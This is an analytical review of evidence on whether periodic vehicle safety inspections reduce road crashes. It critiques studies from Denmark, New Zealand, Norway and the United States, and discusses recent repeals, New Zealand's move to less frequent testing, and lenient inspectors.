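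Comparing cars by time since inspection also misses any benefit that stays constant between tests. If the prospect of a test makes owners look after their cars all year, cars will be equally safe however long ago they were inspected, and safer than they would be without the law. The Danish results give no reason to test cars more often, but, as Olesen and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that Denmark could safely test them less often or stop testing them.

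*Does Periodic Vehicle Inspection Prevent Accidents?* (White, 1986), a much smaller study, did find that risk rose between inspections. It analysed 9,714 inspected cars in the New Zealand township of Levin, where tests were six months apart. The share of crashed cars with a preventable defect that might have contributed to the crash rose with the time since the last inspection, and so did the number of crashed cars relative to the number inspected.

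The size of the increase is a reason to doubt that vehicle deterioration caused all of it. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues give White's coefficient as 0.028 per week in a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events. In the usual form of that model, each extra week multiplies the risk by e^0.028, so the risk doubles over 26 weeks. Average risk across the six months would then be about 47% higher than immediately after a test. If deterioration caused all of this increase, it would account for nearly a third of all crashes, far more than the 1% to 7% that defects plausibly cause. White also found no difference between older and newer cars in how risk changed over time, although older cars develop more defects. Something else that varied with time since inspection, such as how much people drove, may explain much of the increase.

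Several other studies have not found such a rise. *Cost-Effectiveness of Periodic Motor Vehicle Inspection (PMVI)* (Wolfe and O'Day, 1985), a review for the US road-safety regulator, cites two American studies that found no link between accidents and time since inspection. It also describes a random check of 20,000 vehicles in New Jersey, in which 23% failed in the first month after their regular inspection, compared with 39% twelve months after it. Yet a separate study of 3,000 New Jersey accidents that police had linked to defects found no relationship with time since inspection. Defects apparently built up between inspections without a visible increase in the accidents they caused, though police are not good at spotting defects.

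In New Zealand's national data for 2004–2009, Keall and colleagues found that newer cars had fewer crashes per kilometre from about 140 days after an inspection. They estimated distance from the previous year's driving, but some owners may have driven less than that in the later months, particularly once the certificate had expired. The lower rate therefore probably doesn't mean that cars become safer the longer they go without a test.

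### Comparing inspected and uninspected cars

In the Huntsville pilot study, by Schroer and Peyton, inspected cars had a 9.1% lower accident rate. Their owners had volunteered for a free diagnostic inspection, so they may have been more careful drivers. According to Wolfe and O'Day, the inspected cars' accident rate was also at least 5.3% lower after inspection than before.

If both figures are right and nothing else changed, the volunteers had about 4% fewer accidents than other drivers before anyone inspected their cars. Inspection may explain part of the remaining 5.3%. But some owners may have volunteered because they had just had an accident, and their accident rate would probably have fallen without an inspection.

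The most striking result in favour of inspection comes from Auckland. In *Does periodic vehicle inspection reduce car crash injury?*, Blows, Ivers and colleagues (2003) compared 571 drivers of cars in crashes that killed or hospitalised someone with 588 drivers chosen at random on the city's roads. They asked both groups whether the car had a current inspection certificate. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, marijuana use and licence type, cars without a current certificate had 3.08 times the odds of being in a serious crash (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 5.05).

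Martín-delosReyes and colleagues describe this result as a range from 1.87 to 3.08, depending on how the researchers handled missing answers. But 1.87 is the lower end of the confidence interval around 3.08. Their table gives another estimate, 2.67, with an interval from 1.46 to 4.86. All these figures are too large to be the effect of inspection alone.

Uncertified cars presumably have more defects than average, but a car doesn't become three times as dangerous when its certificate expires. If the certificate itself accounted for the odds ratio of 3.08, certification would have prevented about two-thirds of the serious crashes involving uncertified cars, so defects would have to cause most of those crashes. In a conference version of the paper, Blows and colleagues say that defects cause or contribute to at least 12% of crashes, and the more recent New Zealand figure is 3.5%.

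Differences between the drivers are a more likely explanation. Someone who ignores the inspection law may also speed, drive tired or ignore other laws. The researchers adjusted for a few signs of such behavior, such as marijuana use, but their list of adjustments for the certificate analysis does not include speed, seat-belt use or hours of driving.

They did adjust for all three when they analysed tyre pressure, and found that drivers who had not had their tyres checked in the past three months had 1.89 times the odds of a serious crash. Soft tyres are dangerous, but it's hard to believe that a pressure check prevents nearly half of serious crashes. Answers to both questions probably also reflected how careful the driver was. Drivers who had crashed may also have been more willing than others to admit that their certificate had expired, which would have added to the bias.

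In a published reply, *Periodic motor vehicle inspections are not the answer*, Hockey objected that Blows and colleagues had counted all injury crashes, whether or not a defect was involved. If inspection were the cause, the association should be much stronger for crashes involving a defect than for crashes where, say, a driver ran a red light.

A 2022 Spanish study, *Addressing the association between driving with an expired vehicle inspection certificate*, reduces the problem of careless drivers by including only drivers who had been in crashes but had not committed the error or offence involved. Among these 51,305 drivers, those with an expired certificate were no more likely to die or suffer a major injury than those with a valid one (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.25). The study covers only how badly drivers were hurt in crashes, so it doesn't directly contradict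 the Auckland result.

### Twice a year instead of once

Under New Zealand's old rules, cars needed an inspection every year until they were six years old and every six months after that. Keall and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment, analysing crashes over 2.7 million vehicle-years. After allowing for the steady rise in crash risk as cars age, they looked for a sudden drop between the ages of six and seven. They estimated that moving from annual to six-monthly inspections reduced crashes by 8% and the number of faults found at each inspection by 13.5%.

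In later reviews, Martín-delosReyes and colleagues say the 8% was statistically significant, while Olesen and colleagues say it wasn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 15%, which excludes zero, so the result was just significant. The true effect could still be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

Keall and colleagues doubted that the reduction in crashes was as large as 8%. They calculated that 13.5% fewer faults would produce 8% fewer crashes only if repairing a car with a single fault cut its crash risk by about 60%. They thought this unrealistic because crash risk depends so much on the driver. A simpler calculation also suggests a smaller effect. If defects cause 3.5% of crashes, removing 13.5% of defects would prevent about 0.5% of crashes, which is almost at the bottom of the confidence interval.

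The estimate also depends on what would have happened to seven-year-old cars without the extra inspections. The researchers assumed that risk would have kept rising by 7.8% a year. The estimated drop is about the size of one year's increase, so if the risk had levelled off at that age for some other reason, the analysis could have produced much the same 8%. The researchers found a similar levelling-off in the Australian state of Victoria, which has no periodic inspection. Among cars there that their owners had bought new, crash risk rose steeply until the cars were about three years old and then stayed roughly constant until they were eight.

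Victoria requires an inspection when an owner sells a car, and Keall and colleagues used this to estimate the most that annual inspections might reduce crashes there. Among cars five to ten years old when they changed hands, crash risk was higher in the second year of ownership than in the first. If all of the increase came from wear since the inspection, and an annual inspection could undo that wear, crashes in the second year would fall by 3.9%. Some of the increase may instead have come from people driving a newly acquired car differently.

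The researchers estimated that the extra inspections cost New Zealand motorists NZ$250 million a year. Crashes would have had to fall by about 10% to justify that cost. From November 2026, the country is moving cars made before 2000 but less than 40 years old from six-monthly to annual inspections, according to Transporting New Zealand's *WoF inspection frequency to reduce*.

### What the systematic review concluded

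In an earlier review, *The effect of vehicle roadworthiness on crash incidence and severity*, Rechnitzer, Haworth and Kowadlo (2000) reported effects on accident rates ranging from none to a 16% reduction, and warned of serious methodological problems. By Keall and colleagues' count, eight of the ten studies in that review favoured inspection, but most of the ten had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Fosser's trial was the one that found no difference.

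Martín-delosReyes and colleagues used stricter criteria and excluded comparisons of whole states or counties as weak evidence. They searched three databases, found 5,065 separate references, read 54 in full and kept six. The table lists those six studies and the later Danish one.

| Study | Design | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosser, Norway | Randomised trial | 204,000 cars | Annual, one or no periodic inspection | No significant difference |
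| Christensen and Elvik, Norway | Before and after | 253,098 cars | Same cars before and after one, two or three inspections | Crash rate 2.6%, 8.4% and 4.0% higher; only the 8.4% significant |
| Schroer and Peyton, Huntsville | Cohort of volunteers and other owners | About 8,500 inspected cars | Inspected or uninspected | 9.1% fewer crashes |
| White, New Zealand | Cohort | 9,714 cars | Weeks since inspection | Risk rose with time |
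| Blows and colleagues, New Zealand | Case-control | 571 drivers in serious crashes, 588 others | No current certificate or a current one | Odds ratio 3.08 |
| Keall and colleagues, New Zealand | Cohort | 2.7 million vehicle-years | Six-monthly or annual inspection | 8% fewer crashes |
| Olesen and colleagues, Denmark | Case-control | 72,089 crashed cars, 353,733 others | Time since inspection | No significant association |

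Martín-delosReyes and colleagues did not pool the six results into one estimate because the designs, comparisons and types of crash differed too much. An average would have mixed the effect of having any inspection with the effects of a second annual inspection and of an expired certificate. They concluded that the general pattern suggests "periodic inspection is associated with a slight reduction in road crashes", but that because of the studies' limitations a causal contribution "could not be definitely confirmed".

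The "slight reduction" comes entirely from the observational studies, which are the most open to confounding. The quality scores do little to correct for this. The reviewers gave the Huntsville study 7 out of 9, the highest score of any observational study, although owners in the study had chosen whether to have their cars inspected. Fosser's trial got 2 out of 5 on a scale designed for clinical trials, which gives points for blinding.

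The reviewers also call reductions of about 9%, like the one in Huntsville, much more realistic than the Auckland estimate. That is true, but 9% is still about three times the share of crashes that defects seem to cause.

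## What happened where inspections were required, dropped or made less frequent?

Comparing places with and without mandatory inspections can capture benefits that studies of time since inspection miss, such as better maintenance all year round. But the places may also differ in other ways. *Follow Up Testimony* (Collin, 2026), submitted to Vermont's legislature, lists the age of the cars, road salt, enforcement, social and economic conditions, and traffic. Researchers have two main ways to make the comparison fairer.

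### Following many states over time

A fixed-effects panel follows many states for many years and compares each state with itself. Suppose one state keeps its inspections and its death rate falls from 20 to 16 per 100,000 vehicles, while another drops inspections and its rate falls from 25 to 20. Both rates fell by a fifth, so the repeal seems to have made no difference. Someone who looked only at the final rates might blame the repeal because the second state's rate is 25% higher, but it was also 25% higher before the repeal.

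Researchers can do this for all the states at once by fitting an equation such as

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + *β* × (1 if the state requires inspections, otherwise 0) + other factors.

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, such as mountains, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, such as federal standards for new cars. The estimate of *β*, the effect of inspections, therefore depends on the states that changed their rules. Its main weakness is that other things may have changed in those states at about the same time.

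Merrell, Poitras and Sutter (1999), in *The Effectiveness of Vehicle Safety Inspections*, applied this method to the 50 states from 1981 to 1993. When they left out the state effects, inspections appeared to reduce deaths significantly, but the reduction disappeared when they included them. States with inspections had fewer deaths, apparently for other reasons. Merrell and colleagues also found no significant effect on non-fatal injuries.

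The evidence is limited, even with data from 50 states over thirteen years. Only 15 states changed their rules, and some of those changes concerned random inspections by police. Of the 20 changes, 16 came in 1981 or 1982, so for most of these states there is at most one full year of data from before the change.

Many earlier researchers had compared states and reached opposite conclusions. The economist P. D. Loeb found periodic inspections effective. Crain (1980), in *Vehicle Safety Inspection Systems*, found random inspections at least as effective as periodic ones, and cheaper, and argued that federal regulators should consider switching to them permanently. Neither result is reliable, because comparing states can't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of everything else that differs between them.

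### New Jersey's repeal

New Jersey stopped inspecting passenger cars for safety in August 2010 and kept only its emissions test. This saved the state about $12 million a year, according to Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014). Police could still ticket drivers for bald tyres.

*It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compared New Jersey with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that matched New Jersey as closely as possible before it changed its law. Any later difference between the two may be due to the new law. The study used federal records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015 and assigned each crash to the states where the vehicles were registered, since a New Jersey car with bad brakes may crash in Pennsylvania.

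For deaths in crashes involving car failure, the synthetic New Jersey was a weighted average of Massachusetts (41%), Virginia (32%), Rhode Island (26%) and a trace of Louisiana, all of which required inspections throughout. Before the repeal, its yearly death rate had a correlation of 0.78 with New Jersey's, compared with −0.39 for Pennsylvania, the obvious neighbour to use.

After the repeal, New Jersey and its synthetic version did not diverge significantly in total deaths, deaths from car failure or the percentage of crashes involving car failure. New Jersey had slightly fewer deaths from car failure. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Hoagland and Woolley repeated the analysis for each comparison state, pretending that it had repealed its law instead. New Jersey's gap was well within the range of gaps from these pretend repeals.

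This last check is weak evidence that the repeal was harmless, because it could not have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With only 16 comparison states, New Jersey had a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, of showing the largest gap even if the repeal had no effect.

By a rough calculation, the study could have detected a rise in defect-related fatal crashes only if it was about 30% or more, which would mean about 1% more fatal crashes of all kinds. New Jersey had 525 fatal crashes in 2018. If 3% of them involved a recorded defect, that is about 16 a year, or 79 over five years. Chance alone would typically move the five-year total by about 9, and the comparison states add similar noise.

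If New Jersey's inspections had been removing 43% of defective time, as perfect annual inspections do in the earlier model with *k* = 2, dropping them would have raised defect-related crashes by about 75%, which the study should have detected. If they had been removing only 10%, the rise would have been about 11%, and the study would probably have missed it. The New Jersey result is therefore good evidence that the inspections were less effective than perfect ones would be, but it does not rule out a small benefit. It depends on police recording defects in the same way before and after the repeal.

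Hoagland and Woolley also considered whether safer cars had hidden any harm from the repeal. In the summer of 2009, the federal "Cash for Clunkers" scheme paid people to trade in old cars. But the scheme applied to the comparison states too, and New Jersey residents did not buy unusually many new cars under it.

The researchers' simpler comparisons with neighbouring states gave less consistent results. Compared with Pennsylvania, Delaware and New York together, New Jersey had significantly fewer deaths from car failure after the repeal. The researchers attributed this to a poor choice of comparison states, which is more plausible than inspections having caused car failures. When they allowed for a delayed effect, total deaths in New Jersey were somewhat higher than expected at several delays, most clearly at six months. Deaths from car failure did not rise consistently, so something other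 than the repeal probably explains the extra deaths, unless police were missing most of the defects.

### Fewer deaths in states with inspections

Prithvi Acharya and three colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*. They used a fixed-effects panel covering every state and the District of Columbia, and counted only fatal crashes in which every vehicle was a passenger vehicle registered in the state where it crashed. This left over 1.33 million crashes. States with inspections had 5.5% fewer deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 10.6%).

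That estimate comes from data for 1980 to 2017, with some years missing. A second model, with fewer control variables but complete data for 1975 to 2018, gave 2.8%. The researchers call this result significant based on a 90% interval of 0% to 5.6%, but a 95% interval would run from about −0.5% to 6.1%, which includes zero. The second model gave about 3.5% when they measured deaths per mile driven instead of per vehicle, and 2.5% when they measured deaths per resident.

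The 5.5% estimate is hard to reconcile with how few deaths involve defects. Police recorded a defect or similar vehicle factor in just over 3% of fatal crashes between 1975 and 2017. In the earlier model with *k* = 2, perfect annual inspections could prevent 5.5% of deaths only if defects caused about 13% of deaths in uninspected states. Even if owners rarely fixed anything unprompted (*k* = 0.5), defects would have to cause 7% of deaths. The 2.8% estimate is easier to believe because, in that most favourable case, defects would have to cause 3.5% of deaths.

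Supporters of inspection can reply that defects play a larger part in fatal crashes than in crashes generally. In *Economic and Safety Considerations* (2018), Murphy, Jiang and colleagues studied Texas crashes for the state's Department of Public Safety. In 2017, there was one death for every 114 defective passenger vehicles in crashes, compared with one for every 343 vehicles without a defect. They also reported that crashes involving defective vehicles were twice as likely to be fatal. If 3% of all crashes involved defects, and those crashes were twice as likely to be fatal, about 6% of fatal crashes would involve defects.

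However, the 3% in the national data is already a share of fatal crashes, so doubling it would count the extra danger twice. The Texas comparison also overstates the effect of the defects themselves. The defective vehicles in crashes were three years older than the average registered vehicle, and older cars protect their occupants less. Defects were more common in crashes on roads with higher speed limits, where crashes are more often fatal. Police may also look harder for defects after a fatal crash.

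Acharya and colleagues argue that police miss many defects, which is probably true. They estimated that inspections reduced the share of fatal crashes with a recorded vehicle factor by 0.7 percentage points. For inspections to have prevented 5.5% of deaths by removing defects, police would have to be recording a defect in only about one in eight of the crashes that inspections would prevent. But in the ratings that Edwards and Hemans collected, a police officer at the scene would identify about half of the dangerous defects.

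Acharya and colleagues set aside the 0.7-point result because that model explained less than a tenth of the variation between states and years, and concluded that they could not establish any effect on defect-related crashes. But a model that explains little of the variation can still estimate one effect fairly well. A 0.7% reduction in fatal crashes is at least plausible given the other evidence, and an effect that small would probably not have been detectable after New Jersey's repeal.

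Other laws may account for some of the remaining difference. States began to require seat belts in the mid-1980s, soon after many had dropped inspections. If states that kept inspections were also quicker to require seat belts, the estimated effect of inspections could include lives that the belts saved. Merrell and colleagues included seat-belt laws in their equation. Acharya and colleagues did not, arguing that state and year effects should remove this kind of bias, but year effects remove only changes that all states share.

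Inspections could also save lives by pushing old cars off the road, and that benefit would not be limited by the share of crashes that defects cause. There is little sign of this. Poitras and Sutter, in a later study of data from 1953 to 1967, found that inspections did not affect how many old cars people kept or how much money repair shops made. Acharya and colleagues object that most programs were new at the time. But their own 5.5% figure should largely exclude any benefit from a younger fleet, because they adjusted for the average age of vehicles in fatal crashes.

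Acharya and colleagues also checked their result using instrumental variables. This method needs an "instrument", something that affects deaths only by making a state more or less likely to require inspections. Researchers can then use only the differences in inspection laws that the instrument predicts, which should be free of confounding. The two instruments were the share of a state's fatal crashes three years earlier that involved speeding and the share that involved drunk driving. The coefficient was −0.41, which means about 34% fewer deaths in states with inspections.

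This is more than ten times the share of fatal crashes with a recorded defect. The researchers took it as a sign that inspections reduce deaths and that 5.5% is an underestimate. A more likely explanation is that the instruments are invalid. The researchers say that high rates of speeding and drunk driving lead states to add police, lower speed limits and redesign roads, and that these measures reduce deaths. The instruments therefore affect deaths independently of inspections. The researchers also report that a Sargan test rejected the null hypothesis that the instruments are valid, which normally counts against using them.

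The inspection industry paid for part of this research. CITA, which represents inspection bodies, says in *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* that it partially supported the study, and the paper lists CITA among the sponsors of a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helped to fund the work. This doesn't make the result wrong, and CITA's summary gives the lower figure of 2.8%. But CITA also commissioned the ratings by Edwards and Hemans, so the industry has funded two of the main pieces of evidence that inspections matter more than police records suggest.

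Overall, the American comparisons suggest that inspections prevent somewhere between 0% and 3% of deaths, and probably less than 1%.

### Countries and periods with worse cars

Inspections should prevent more crashes where cars are in worse condition. The older American studies are consistent with this. Theodore Keeler, using county data, found that inspections were effective in 1970 but not in 1980. Hoagland and Woolley point out that the results of such studies depend more on when they were published than on their methods, and that earlier studies tended to favour inspection. Cars may have become reliable enough for inspections to matter less.

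Some of the early estimates are still too large. Loeb and Gilad analysed deaths in New Jersey from 1929 to 1979 and concluded that inspections prevented over 300 a year, or about 20%. For perfect annual inspections to have that effect with *k* = 2, defects would have had to cause nearly half of all deaths. Roads, cars and emergency medicine also changed greatly over those fifty years, and the study had no comparison state. When Christopher Garbacz added a measure of drivers' accident costs to Loeb's later model, the effect of inspections disappeared.

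Comparing a country before and after it introduces inspections has the same problem. Costa Rica and Türkiye both set up modern inspection schemes in the 2000s, which was a bigger change than dropping one test of mostly reliable cars. But a fall in deaths afterwards could also come from newer cars, better roads or stricter policing. A convincing study would need to show that defect-related crashes fell faster than other crashes, and that the fall was no larger than the share of crashes caused by defects before the scheme.

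That share might be as high as 27% in some developing countries, which is the highest estimate Martín-delosReyes and colleagues cite for them. With *k* = 2, perfect annual inspections would then prevent about 12% of crashes, or 6% if inspectors found only half of the defects. A benefit of that size would be worth having, and a reasonably large study could detect it. But 12% is the most that an optimistic reading of the data would support, so if inspections were credited with cutting a country's deaths by a third, the fall would need some other explanation.

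### The American repeals of 2025 and 2026

Murphy and colleagues strongly recommended that Texas keep its inspections, but the legislature abolished them for non-commercial vehicles from January 2025. New Hampshire's scheme effectively ended a year later, and Louisiana is ending its inspections too. A bill in New Jersey would bring inspections back.

In Texas, inspections could have justified their cost by preventing a small percentage of road deaths. Murphy and colleagues estimated that inspections cost the owners of 19 million vehicles $307 million a year, or about $16 each, not including repairs. Texas had 3,642 road deaths in 2018. If inspections prevented 5.5% of deaths, they saved about 210 lives a year at about $1.5 million each, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation. If they prevented 0.2%, they saved about seven lives a year at over $40 million each.

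If preventing a death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies now assume, inspections would pay for themselves by preventing about 0.8% of deaths. The true threshold could be lower, because the state collected $150 million of the money and spent only $31 million of it on the program. The other $119 million was in effect a tax, which moved money from drivers to the state without using it up. Excluding it lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. Counting prevented injuries would lower the threshold further, while counting the cost of repairs would raise it. Either way, whether inspections are worth their cost depends on whether they prevent slightly more or slightly less than 1% of deaths, and none of the American studies can measure an effect that precisely.

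Hoagland and Woolley estimate that inspections cost $24 to $55 per vehicle elsewhere, and argue that states could save more lives by spending the money on measures such as enforcing seat-belt and drink-driving laws. This is a reasonable argument against inspections even if they work, but it is less persuasive if drivers keep the money, as most presumably will.

Opinions in Texas remain divided. Marketplace's *Do safety inspections make your car safer* (2025) quotes a business owner named Barnes, who expects cars to become unsafe. Barnes's stations, which could finish an inspection in nine minutes, have all closed since the repeal. Subasish Das of Texas State University told Marketplace that a 2019 study found no evidence that inspections improved safety in the states that had them, though it covered only fatal crashes. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Das and others in support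 of inspections, because vehicle owners in states with inspections filed fewer defect complaints with federal regulators. Fewer complaints could mean fewer defects, but most of the complaints were unrelated to any accident.

It is too early to say whether the repeals have caused more crashes. Texas has gone without inspections for less than two years, and cars that passed a test in late 2024 still had some of the benefit in 2025. In the model with *k* = 2 and perfect annual inspections, a little over half of the eventual rise in defects would appear in the first year after a repeal.

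Total deaths will be a poor guide even when more data are available. A 1% rise in Texas would mean about 36 more deaths a year, but chance typically moves the annual total by about 60. Fatal crashes with a recorded defect would be more informative. Texas probably has about 100 of these a year, and chance would typically move that number by about 10, so a rise of a third would soon be noticeable. However, drivers in some urban counties still need an annual emissions test, which might prompt them to have other faults fixed.

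New Hampshire alone has too few fatal crashes to settle the question. It had 134 in 2018, and perhaps four of those involved a recorded defect.

### Less frequent inspections in New Zealand

New Zealand has made its inspections less frequent twice. In 2014 it moved vehicles made since the start of 2000 from six-monthly to annual tests. According to the country's Ministry of Transport, later evaluations found a statistically significant increase in vehicles' likelihood of being in a crash involving a vehicle fault. This is some of the best evidence that inspection frequency affects defect-related crashes, although the effect on total crashes must have been much smaller. The share of crashes with a recorded defect fell from 4.3% in 2004 to below 2% in recent years. The ministry says this may be due to better vehicles, maintenance and inspections, but also to gaps in reporting.

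The second change began in November 2026. Most cars between four and fourteen years old now need a test every two years instead of every year, and new cars have their second test after four years instead of three. According to *Changes to light vehicle inspections from 1 November 2026*, from the national transport agency (NZTA), the two-yearly schedule applies first to cars registered since November 2019, and those registered between November 2013 and October 2019 move to it a year later.

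*Cost-Benefit Analysis of changes to vehicle safety inspection frequencies* (Swift, 2025) estimated the effects for the Ministry of Transport. The table compares the two main options, which differ in the vehicle age at which annual tests begin.

| | Annual tests from age ten | Annual tests from age fourteen (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inspections per year | 0.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Extra crashes per year that kill or seriously injure someone | 0.7–2.4 | 2.9–6.6 |
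| Net benefit, 2027–2055 | NZ$1.9–2.8 billion | NZ$2.6–4.1 billion |
| Benefits divided by costs | 8.0–29.0 | 4.8–11.6 |

The often-quoted range of NZ$1.9 billion to NZ$4.1 billion covers both options. The range for the option the government chose starts at NZ$2.6 billion.

New Zealand has about 2,300 crashes a year that kill or seriously injure someone, so the extra 2.9 to 6.6 would be an increase of 0.1% to 0.3%. Compared with the roughly 82 such crashes a year that involve a recorded defect, the increase would be about 4% to 8%.

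Swift extrapolated from how crash risk had changed with the time since a car's last inspection. The estimate therefore excludes any benefit that stays constant between inspections, as well as defects that make injuries worse without causing crashes, such as faulty seat belts. These omissions could make it too low. It could also be too high, because it doesn't account for owners who would arrange their own checks. Swift adjusted the figures upwards because police miss some defects.

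The benefits are also uncertain. They include savings on fees, time and repairs, and the repair savings assume that some repairs under the old schedule were unnecessary or too early. The Ministry of Transport argues that the net benefit is large enough that the change would be worthwhile even if the costs were much higher than expected.

Officials disagreed about how often to test cars between ten and fourteen years old. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport, NZTA wanted to keep testing them annually. It expected drivers to take two or three years to get used to checking their own cars, and thought more people might die or be seriously injured in the meantime. It also feared that some inspection businesses would close, particularly in small communities. The ministry estimated that including these cars in the move to less frequent testing would increase the cut in inspections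 from 25% to 32%, and that the industry could then lose up to 703 full-time jobs. But it thought garages would survive because they earn most of their money from repairs.

The ministry preferred the later threshold as a "higher-risk, higher-benefit option". Compared with starting annual tests at ten, it avoids about 400,000 more inspections a year and causes roughly two to four more serious crashes, or about one for every 100,000 to 180,000 inspections avoided. At NZ$50 to NZ$90 per inspection, drivers would save roughly NZ$5 million to NZ$16 million in fees for each extra serious crash, not counting their time.

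RNZ (2025) reported that the Motor Trade Association wanted a more cautious change. It asked the government to keep the second test at three years and to allow two-yearly tests only for cars between three and seven years old. Its members would lose business if tests were less frequent, but they also see what condition cars are in. The association argued that new cars can cover enough distance in three years to wear out their tyres and brakes, which is a fair objection to any schedule based on age alone. Some members of the public suggested basing inspections on distance instead. Officials agreed that distance was arguably a better guide to a car's condition, but thought the idea too difficult to introduce before the country starts charging all vehicles by distance.

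To offset the risk, the government has raised the fine for driving with a certificate that expired more than two months ago from NZ$200 to NZ$350, and the fine for illegal tyres from NZ$150 to NZ$350. Inspectors will also check for warning lights from automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems. For the worst cars, the fines may matter more than the inspection schedule, since officials estimate that between 11% and 19% of vehicles don't have a valid certificate.

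In 2025, the European Commission proposed making tests more frequent by requiring them annually for cars more than ten years old. Most national ministers are unconvinced, so the proposal may not become law in that form. In the model with *k* = 2, moving every car from perfect two-yearly tests to perfect annual ones would prevent only about another 0.6% of crashes. New Zealand's estimates suggest the real figure would be lower.

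New Zealand may eventually provide better evidence, because cars of different ages are changing schedule at different times. Researchers could compare cars registered just before November 2019 with those registered just after, which for a year will be almost the same age but on different schedules. The effect may be too small to detect, because New Zealand has so few defect-related crashes. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Vehicle inspections will need to change* criticised the government's lack of clear objectives for inspections with measurable effects. In an October 2025 impact statement on the Ministry for Regulation's website, officials recommended evaluating how the changes were working after two years and their effect on safety after five, which would be late 2031.

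## Why might inspections find defects and still not reduce crashes?

In 2014, more than 529,000 vehicles in Pennsylvania, about 20% of the state's total according to GAO, needed repairs to pass their safety inspection. In Virginia, the figure was 19%. Yet researchers have struggled to find any effect of inspections on crashes.

The Pennsylvania failure rate may be wrong. GAO lists only 2.7 million registered vehicles in the state, while Virginia, which has fewer people, had 7.5 million. If the 529,000 failures cover all of Pennsylvania, the rate was well below 20%. But half a million repairs should still have made some difference.

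Inspections may find defects without reducing crashes partly because defects cause only about 3% of crashes. Many failures also involve parts that rarely matter in a crash. In Utah, the most common problem was glass, a category that includes tinted windows and mirrors, with 47,172 failures. But trivial faults can't be the whole explanation, because Virginia's inspectors rejected 700,000 vehicles for brake problems.

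Inspections might also fail to reduce crashes because owners would have fixed the defects anyway, inspectors miss or ignore defects, drivers take more risks in a repaired car, or predictable schedules make people less careful between checks.

### Would owners have fixed the defects anyway?

Poitras and Sutter (2002), in *Policy Ineffectiveness or Offsetting Behavior*, looked for signs that inspections lead to extra repairs. If they do, old cars should become more expensive to keep, so some owners will scrap them or sell them in states without inspections. Repair shops should also earn more. The study covered 1953 to 1967, when 13 states changed their inspection rules and no state yet tested emissions. They found no significant effect on repair revenue or on the number of cars at least 12 years old, and concluded that inspections do not improve the condition of cars.

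The result for repair revenue is weaker evidence than it seems, because inspections could make cars safer by prompting earlier repairs without increasing revenue. If an inspection leads an owner to replace worn brake pads in March instead of June, the garage earns the same that year, but the car spends three fewer months with bad brakes.

Poitras and Sutter also argue from theory that inspections can make a large difference only if they force owners to pay for expensive repairs. Owners already have a good reason to pay for cheap ones, because if their brakes fail, the resulting crash will almost certainly involve their own car. This assumes, however, that owners know about the faults. A dead brake light is cheap to replace, but the driver may not notice it, and the person most at risk may be the driver behind.

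Other evidence suggests that inspections do improve cars. Christensen and Elvik found far fewer defects in cars in Norway after inspections. In New Jersey, cars failed random checks less often in the month after their regular inspection than a year later.

A more recent paper, *Externalities of Policy-Induced Scrappage*, uses the repeals of inspection in different states to estimate that ending inspections increased the number of vehicles by 3–4% on average. This suggests that inspections had made some cars too expensive to keep, an effect that Poitras and Sutter looked for and did not find.

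Both results could be right for their own periods. In the earlier study, cars at least 12 years old made up about 10% of the fleet. If repeal had increased the whole fleet by 3–4%, and all the extra cars were old, a 30–40% rise in the number of old cars would have been hard to miss. Cars now last longer. According to GAO, the average age of American passenger vehicles rose from 8.4 years in 1995 to 11.4 in 2013, so more owners must now choose between repairing an old car and scrapping it.

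Some owners might do only enough to pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts* (Hubbard, 2001) cites research suggesting that California drivers who failed an emissions test got repairs that left their cars "clean for a day". This is probably less of a problem for safety inspections. A mechanic may be able to adjust an engine just for the test, but new brake pads stay on the car afterwards.

### Inspectors who miss defects or ignore them

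The random check in New Jersey also gives a rough estimate of how many defects inspectors miss. Among cars inspected within the past month, 23% failed the check. The failure rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a month after that, so new faults explain little of the 23%, and about 22% of cars must have left the inspection station with a fault. Just before an inspection, 39% of cars were faulty, so inspections seem to have dealt with fewer than half of the faulty cars. The random check may have been stricter than a normal inspection, in which case the regular inspectors did better than this suggests.

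Some inspectors deliberately pass faulty cars. GAO interviewed officials in 15 states, and those in 11 said overseeing inspections was a challenge. States with private stations use some combination of routine, random and undercover audits. One state tightened its rules in 2012 to stop stations from issuing stickers to cars that should have failed, and another made mechanics scan their fingerprints before some inspections.

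A garage that fails a car may earn money from the repair, but it may also lose the customer. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied which matters more, using emissions tests in California. Private garages did the official tests, but state officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. For similar cars, the private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. They could warm up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or be lenient when checking the equipment under the bonnet.

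The pattern of failures suggests that inspectors were trying to please customers. Inspectors at new-car dealerships did not favour newer cars whose warranties covered emissions repairs, presumably because a pass would have saved the owner little. Chain stores failed more cars than independent garages. Hubbard explains that when a firm has many inspectors, each has less to gain personally from keeping a customer happy. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month would cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue.

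Competition seems to make garages more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which genuine repairs could not explain.

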